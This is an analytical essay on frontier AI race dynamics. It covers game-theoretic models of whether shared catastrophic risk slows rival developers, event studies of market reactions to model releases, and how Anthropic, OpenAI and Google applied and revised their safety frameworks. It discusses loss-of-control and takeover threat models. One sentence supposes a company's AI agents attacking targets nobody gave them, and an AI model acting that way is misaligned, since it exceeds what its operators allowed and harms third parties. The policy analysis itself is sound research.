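The founders all argue that powerful AI is coming regardless, so a careful developer should get there before a careless one. Tan (2026) formally models this kind of pre-emptive race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Even if each founder is right about their own company, the result could still be a faster race, because every new company hires researchers, raises money and gives the others one more competitor to fear. The 2015 plan to beat Google may even have sped up Google's progress, since OpenAI's chatbot ended Google's caution about releasing its own.

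Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the people most opposed to building superhuman AI, and has warned for two decades that it could kill everyone. Yet in February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

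Altman can speak to that last point first-hand, and the 2015 email is consistent with it. "More than anyone else" is hard to believe, because the person it describes neither invented the methods nor paid for the computers, and Altman had an obvious motive to tease a critic. Still, a safety warning also implies that the technology will be enormously powerful, and some people respond to that by pursuing it.

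### How investors react to new models

If breakthroughs attract money, prices in financial markets should move when companies release new models. Economists test this with event studies, which compare prices around a set of dates with prices at other times.

Share prices have moved after major AI releases. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, cited by Borri and colleagues, found that after ChatGPT's release, shares in the firms whose work was most exposed to such AI rose about 5 percent relative to the least exposed. Borri and colleagues sorted companies by how closely their share prices had moved with growth in AI use. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percent after adjusting for standard influences such as company size. The adjusted figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard.

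The exposed companies' shares outperformed the other group's by an average of 0.60 percent a week overall and 0.34 percent in weeks without a frontier release, which suggests that investors revise their views continuously. This gap does not measure new money going into AI, though a higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money.

Government bonds offer a different test, because their payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. People who expect AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, have less reason to save, so either belief should push long-term interest rates up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities.

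To test whether this was luck, they picked random dates within the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, which is not statistically significant. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases at which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier.

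In the simplest economic model, the fall means the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. Neither is what one would expect after good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI enriching wealthy households that save much of their income by buying safe bonds.

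Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives reasons for more caution. He added open models, which anyone can download, to an earlier version of their study, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases, rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, and hardly moved on average. He also found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had moved made no meaningful difference. Added together, the effects in that earlier version imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average yield was only about 4.25 percent.

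The bond studies are some evidence that investors pay attention to new models, but they show no sign that releases frighten investors. Even if the findings are correct, the effect on developers' costs would be small. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower saves a company $10 million a year on $10 billion of borrowing.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think companies warn about AI because danger makes a product sound powerful. If that were the general explanation, most warnings would come from people who profit from AI, at times when they have something to sell. These people would not ask for anything that would hurt their business, and they would dwell on what future models might do and say little about the faults of present ones.

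Some warnings are consistent with commercial self-interest. The chief executives who signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI did not commit themselves to anything. That same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, a requirement that OpenAI could afford more easily than a small competitor could. In February 2019, OpenAI got a great deal of publicity by withholding the full version of its model GPT-2 as too risky. It released the full version that November, and no disaster followed.

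Other warnings are much harder to explain this way. Altman's 2015 email was private, and OpenAI did not exist yet. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Yudkowsky sells no AI and wants governments to shut down frontier development. Such people may be mistaken, and some gain attention or sell books, but they are not advertising a model.

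The charge that warnings are marketing is plausible for some statements by executives, but it doesn't explain the warnings in general. It also matters less for the pace of development than one might think, because sincere warnings can speed up development too. Yudkowsky's warnings were clearly not marketing, yet if Altman is right, they helped to start two frontier developers. The event studies can't show whether executives' warnings attract investment, because they look at the dates of model releases.

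### Breakthroughs that made people hold back

OpenAI released its first language model openly, but it worried that people might use larger ones to run influence campaigns. It therefore released GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, and from GPT-3 onwards kept its main models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Björkegren relates that observers noticed this secrecy began just as the models became commercially useful, when it would also let the company keep more of their value. The policy restricted access to the models but did not stop the research, and GPT-3 followed in 2020.

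Anthropic gave up more by holding back a model. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. It could have had a chatbot on the market months before ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

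Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots in 2022, and for Anthropic this meant giving up a chance to be first. But their restraint depended on no competitor releasing a similar product, and both released their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

Cases of investors turning down a frontier developer because its models had become too capable are hard to find. The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were reacting to a breakthrough, but they feared weaker demand for chips, not danger. An investor who refused on safety grounds might never say so, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such refusals are rare. Some investors who worry about safety may also fund the developer that seems most careful, as Tallinn did.

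## If rivals come to think the danger greater, do they slow down?

A warning that alarms one developer usually alarms its competitors too, which could give them all more reason to wait. Economists and philosophers have used formal models of AI races between companies or states to test whether this slows the race, and have reached opposite conclusions. In some models, a greater shared danger makes no difference to the race. In others, a large enough danger makes stopping the best choice for everyone. Most of the disagreement is about what a competitor can expect if it waits.

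### A danger that cancels out

In Tan's model, two rivals can each deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V, the prize, which is the value of AGI that works safely
- I, the leader's cost of deploying it
- π, the chance that it is safe
- D, the loss that each rival suffers if it is not
- S, the follower's share of the prize

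The expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a global disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader. A rival wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. When we set the two equal, the disaster cancels out, and what remains is the racing threshold:

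V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the prize is worth more than this, each rival wants to get in ahead of the other, however large D is. The break-even threshold is the prize at which the leader expects neither a gain nor a loss, and it does depend on D:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and the chance of safety is 0.8. The racing threshold is then 12.5 whatever the size of the disaster. The break-even threshold is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. With a prize of 20, the payoffs are:

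| Loss in a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 |

Each rival expects to lose by deploying but still prefers to be first. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. He concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race if it only makes people expect a worse disaster.

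Tan's paper also gives a formula for when this region exists, but the formula contains V and does not follow from the thresholds, neither of which depends on V. The condition we need is simply that the racing threshold is lower than the break-even threshold. For S below one half, that simplifies to

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any shared disaster creates a range of prizes for which rivals race at an expected loss. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, D has to exceed 25 in the example for such a range to exist. The correction doesn't affect Tan's main result, because the disaster still cancels out of the racing threshold.

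Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar result in a model with many firms, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

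### News about the chance of success

The chance of safety, π, still affects the decision even though the size of the disaster, D, cancels out. Suppose a warning convinces both rivals that π is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The racing threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. With a prize of 20, going first now leaves a rival 2 worse off than following, again whatever the size of D, so neither wants to be the one to deploy. If the system is unsafe, the leader loses the prize and the disaster occurs. The loss of the prize affects the decision because only the leader bears it.

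News that success is less likely can therefore deter rivals when news of a bigger disaster cannot. A real incident would probably bring both kinds of news. If a company's agents attack targets nobody gave them, people learn more about how much damage such agents could do and that the company's alignment methods work less well than it thought. Tan considers only the lesson about damage when arguing that warning shots fail.

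Even so, the delay may be much too short. In the model, π rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is how quickly that research succeeds. With a prize of 20, the rivals start racing again once π passes 0.5. A developer without a rival, facing a loss of 100, would wait until π reached 0.92. Getting from 0.4 to 0.5 takes 36 percent more research time than the rivals have already spent, whereas 0.92 would take almost five times as much in total.

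A warning can also change how valuable people think waiting is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories deciding how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, delay gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and each laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research. If safety research turns out to be a quarter less productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises to 86 percent. The laboratories then raise capability research to 95 percent of their computing power, the most the model allows, because they now learn too little from a month of waiting to justify the sacrifice.

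These percentages come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The laboratories also speed up, though only to 61 percent, if safety research becomes a quarter more productive. Still, the example shows that bad news can lead people to conclude that there is no point in waiting.

### Racing to forestall a less careful rival

So far, both rivals have had the same chance of deploying safely. Many AI companies' founders believed that they would be more careful than the competition, and Tan adds this belief to the model. With S = 0, the racing threshold becomes

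V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

where π_self is the developer's estimate of its own chance of deploying safely and π_rival is its estimate for the rival. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.7, and D is 50. The threshold is then 6.25, half of the original 12.5. If D rises to 100, the threshold falls to zero, so the developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from deploying first. Greater fear does affect the race here, but it speeds it up.

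Both rivals can believe this about themselves at the same time. At least one of them must be wrong, but both will race harder.

An incident may therefore affect the developer that caused it differently from everyone else. Start again from 0.8 and 0.7 with D at 50, and suppose the developer's own system fails so badly that the developer lowers its estimate of itself to 0.6. Its racing threshold rises from 6.25 to 25. If instead the rival's system fails and the developer lowers its estimate of the rival to 0.5, the threshold drops below zero and the developer thinks it urgent to beat the rival. So an incident that everyone blames on one company's carelessness could slow that company and hurry the others. If they see it as evidence that nobody's methods work, all of them have reason to slow down.

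### What if the rival would wait too?

Tan's follower is someone whose rival deploys. The model has no payoff for the case in which nobody does. Suppose we add one and set it to zero for both sides, keeping D at 100 and the other numbers as before. A rival's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do:

| Size of the prize | If the other is about to deploy | If the other will wait |
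|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait | Wait |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Deploy first | Wait |
| Above 37.5 | Deploy first | Deploy |

Just above 37.5, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by deploying regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither deployed. Above 62.5, the prize is large enough that deployment increases their combined payoff. In the middle row, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to do whatever the other does and both prefer waiting together to racing.

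The middle row is Tan's suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5, and a prize of 50, which used to create a prisoner's dilemma, now falls inside it. Tan sees the widening as bad news because he expects the rival to deploy. But a mutual pause would also hold in more situations, provided each side trusted the other to keep to it. In this version of the model, a greater danger can therefore make restraint possible, though it isn't enough to produce it.

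Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue along these lines that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, works out how likely a disaster has to be. If winning is worth W and a disaster costs D, a state prefers not to betray a rival that is waiting once the chance of disaster exceeds

W / (W + D)

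A 10 percent chance of disaster is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state that betrays a waiting rival will not lose to it.

One commenter on the post objects that the people in charge may see the stakes differently. For an individual leader, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which makes W enormous. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50 percent before the leader would prefer to hold back. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails below roughly that level for another reason. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash is criticising, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act.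 If a rival secretly builds it and succeeds, retaliation comes too late. This is a serious reason not to trust a rival, but it doesn't show that a state would want to betray a rival it knew was waiting.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, also finds that restraint can be stable. According to Tan's summary, restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the report's players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and must each assume that the other will accelerate.

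Tan's assumption describes the AI industry in 2026 fairly well, since every major developer is pressing on. But he assumes this behaviour rather than deriving it. Developers decide repeatedly whether to continue, and each can consider what the others have done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that treats its rival's haste as given may be partly responsible for it.

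### How much must a state fear losing control?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can save time by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In this model, the harm from a disaster can't exceed the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm to be much greater, which is a more suitable assumption if the disaster might be human extinction.

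Their players are two states that can either race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured on the same scale, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage W (1 if the loser gets nothing) and the uncertainty σ about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. If the winner was racing, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. If the winner had paused, there is none. A state's expected payoff is

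P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ is the other state's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Take two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 percent but accepts the 15 percent risk, so its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is worse than 0.5 if C is above 1.6. If the rival races, a much higher C is needed before a state prefers to pause. The formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched states:

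| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, in the range Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race. Between the thresholds, in Trust, each state wants to do what the other does. Above the second threshold, in Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any assurance.

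The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a large gap between the states. Suppose the leading state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. For C between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The other state races because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Growing fear of losing control would slow the leader first, and the other state only once C passed 3.7.

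The cost of disaster matters in this model, unlike in Tan's, because restraint here reduces the danger. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no disaster. Its pause therefore lowers the overall risk from 15 percent to about 12. If C is large enough, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of the prize. In Tan's model, the follower cannot change the risk, so the cost of disaster cancels out.

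Roussel and colleagues, though, make a pause look rather attractive by assuming that it removes all danger and that a state that pauses can still win the whole prize. A ban that lasted decades, or still left some risk at the end, would be less attractive. The authors, two of whom work with the Future of Life Institute, cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control, but none of this evidence measures C as heads of government see it.

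*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. In the example with equal states, officials who would race at 15 percent risk even against a rival that had paused must put C below 1.6, which means they think losing control of superintelligence is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Some people may believe that, but it is an odd belief about a disaster that could kill everyone, including the winners.

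### Does the winner take all?

Tan's result depends on the follower getting almost nothing. That assumption may fit a contest between states if superintelligence brings military dominance, but it has fit the AI business poorly so far. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, and the ones behind still find customers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that earn profits continuously and can advance their capabilities at any speed from 0 to 1. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike, at a hazard rate λ, and end both firms' profits for good.

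If λ is constant, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting agreement to keep pace with safety research can hold.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.
- Between the two, racing and pacing are both stable.

The lower cutoff is how much faster the firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A warning that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.8 would make pacing possible, and one that raised it to 1.2 would rule out permanent racing. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms lose less by waiting for it.

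In this model, a late warning may still fail to slow the leader down. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up costs so much profit and involves so much danger in the meantime that the leader prefers to keep racing.

Gan estimates how much of the race comes from the contest between laboratories. If they agreed on a common speed, slowing down by a month would be worthwhile if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. For a laboratory that is racing, the reduction would have to be at least 8.3 points. About 7.5 of those points come from the contest for commercial leadership, and another 0.5 from each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger. If the prize depended less on arriving early, a much smaller reduction in hazard would be enough for laboratories to slow down.

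In Gan's main example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If one laboratory adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would also slow down somewhat, but the risk would fall only to 57 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

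### Can rivals see each other stop?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms each advance until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

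If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, both stop, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will see this and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, there are also outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, they race until disaster strikes, even when both are rational.

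Somewhat faster detection can make things worse by giving each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. This problem disappears when detection is very fast.

A company can also hide progress by holding back its best models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals learn of a new model only when the company deploys it. The company can then break an agreement and build a lead before anyone notices. In the intermediate range of risk, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR see internal models, so that rivals find out sooner.

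*Racing to the precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information, finding that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But its teams choose how safe to be only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what their rivals do. It may therefore be harmful for rivals to learn who is ahead but helpful for them to learn who has stopped, although in practice the same inspection might reveal both.

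Tan expects inspections of rivals' progress to reduce the pressure to rush in some cases and increase it in others. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can concentrate on safety. But if they report that a rival has nearly built AGI, the developer that is behind may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

### Liability and shared prizes

Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to do so. One is to make the leader pay privately for unsafe deployment. A developer would hand over a large bond in advance and lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. It would have to do this before deploying, because after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. The follower pays nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out. If the bond is B and S = 0, the racing threshold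 becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)B) / π

Tan shows that a bond of 2D makes the rivals wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them combined. In the example with D at 100, a bond of 200 raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. This equation assumes that the developer loses the bond only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. But under the rule Tan describes, a developer without a certificate loses the bond whatever happens. In that case, a bond of 40 would be enough.

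Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a bond worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller bond would still raise the threshold, and a full one might be feasible for serious but survivable disasters. The scheme also needs an authority that can collect from both sides, which exists for two American companies but not for the United States and China. A developer that expected to win everything might also consider the bond an acceptable price.

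The other proposal is to give the follower a larger share of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share extreme profits from AI. If the follower gets a quarter, the racing threshold doubles to 25. At 40 percent it reaches 62.5, and the suicide region disappears for D = 100. At 50 percent, being first no longer brings any advantage. The share needed rises with the danger, to 49 percent for D = 1,000, so a share agreed before a warning might be too small after it. The follower would also have to trust the winner to pay, because it could not force a winner that had gained total dominance to do so.

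Gan considers sharing during the race, so that it does not depend on the winner's goodwill. If every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish with a delay and keep some research private, and what they published would also reach foreign rivals.

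## What have AI companies done when their own tests showed danger?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published plans for what they will do if their own tests show that a model is dangerous. Several models have since reached the limits set in those plans. The companies mostly responded with filters, monitoring and tighter security, and in a few cases restricted who could use a model. No test result is known to have stopped a training run before August 2026.

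### Deciding before the result is in

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. The company has to describe the ability, choose tests for it and decide what to do if a model passes them. Doing this early is better, because a company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong reason to find it safe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For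 a Critical model, which could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI can't watch novices build weapons, so it tests its models on related tasks instead. Its biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include problems such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. A score above a preset level suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. A group of senior staff then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. The process relies on judgment much more than the term "if-then" suggests, and the people who apply it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

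### Claude Opus 4, from test to safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company released all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

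Anthropic began preparing well before any model reached that threshold. In October 2024, it described the safeguards it was planning, including classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers as they appear) and a procedure for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started putting ASL-3 in place even though its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, because a later one probably would.

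That model was Claude Opus 4. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The trial didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the groups were small and people who can write a plan can't necessarily carry it out. But the policy required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not yet been able to show that for Opus 4.

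On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, describes two of the safeguards added under ASL-3, a filter against weapons-related requests and a limit on outbound network traffic. A model's weights are a very large file, so with the limit in place a thief would need a long time to copy them out. Anthropic announced no delay to the release or pause in training, and it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August.

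Anthropic had also made the requirements a little easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from someone who had found a jailbreak than from an employee who stole the model. That may well be right, but the change shows that companies that set their own requirements can loosen them shortly before they apply.

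### OpenAI and Google reach the same point

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product classed as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the classification as a precaution. It applied the safeguards for a High model and released the product the same day.

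Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Google's best model that spends longer on each problem, triggered the warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had presented Deep Think on 20 May 2025 and said it would take extra time for safety evaluations. It gave the model to trusted testers first, then released it on 1 August with additional safeguards.

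| Model | Safeguards | Access | Release date | Training of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Filters, limits on outbound traffic | Paying customers | No announced delay | No announced pause |
| ChatGPT agent | Stronger misuse safeguards and security | Paying subscribers | No announced delay | No announced pause |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Additional misuse safeguards | Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan | About ten weeks after Google presented it | No announced pause |

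Google's ten-week delay is the only one visible in the table, and some of that time probably went to ordinary product work. The high price of access probably had more to do with the cost of running the model than with concerns about biology.

The classification soon became routine. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025 and released it. A year later, it treated new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, in an update that gave even free users a more capable model. These releases would be reassuring if the safeguards improved as fast as the models. A High classification is also no longer a sign that a release will be unusual.

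### Holding a model back

Companies have sometimes kept a model from the public instead. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, then released it after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about a year and released it in response to competitors. Neither company released its model because someone had found a way to make it safe.

The limits companies set in 2026 were mostly about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and set no date for releasing other models of that class. But Anthropic kept developing models, and by August its *Risk Report* (2026)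 was assessing one called Mythos 5.

A restriction like this gives defenders time only until someone else releases a comparable model. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released one that could break into well-protected systems, although it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

### What became of the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed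 a threshold without equivalent ones, so the promise was already conditional more than a year before the policy's best-known revision.

That revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since July and still current in December, keeps that structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

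The timing gives critics some reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But at that threshold, the old policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, not an automatic pause. A complete rewrite must also have taken more than two weeks. Anthropic was more plausibly responding to the approach of demanding requirements in general than trying to escape this one.

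Anthropic's current policy still contains two promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

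The limit on the first promise matters less than it appears to, because a leader usually gains little by pausing for longer than its lead. The second is the kind of promise that can hold in a stag hunt. But both require good evidence about competitors. In what seems the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic has said only that it would strongly consider a pause, without promising to delay.

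The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If, for example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows 9-fold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, so the combined effect would grow 81-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, which is close to doubling, though the baselines may differ.

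In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. AI could therefore do most of the research, at today's already high speed, without triggering either promise.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public. In response, the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

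OpenAI also changed its promises. Its 2023 framework limited the development and deployment of models based on their level of risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. This change was smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could pass under either version if its safeguards were good enough.

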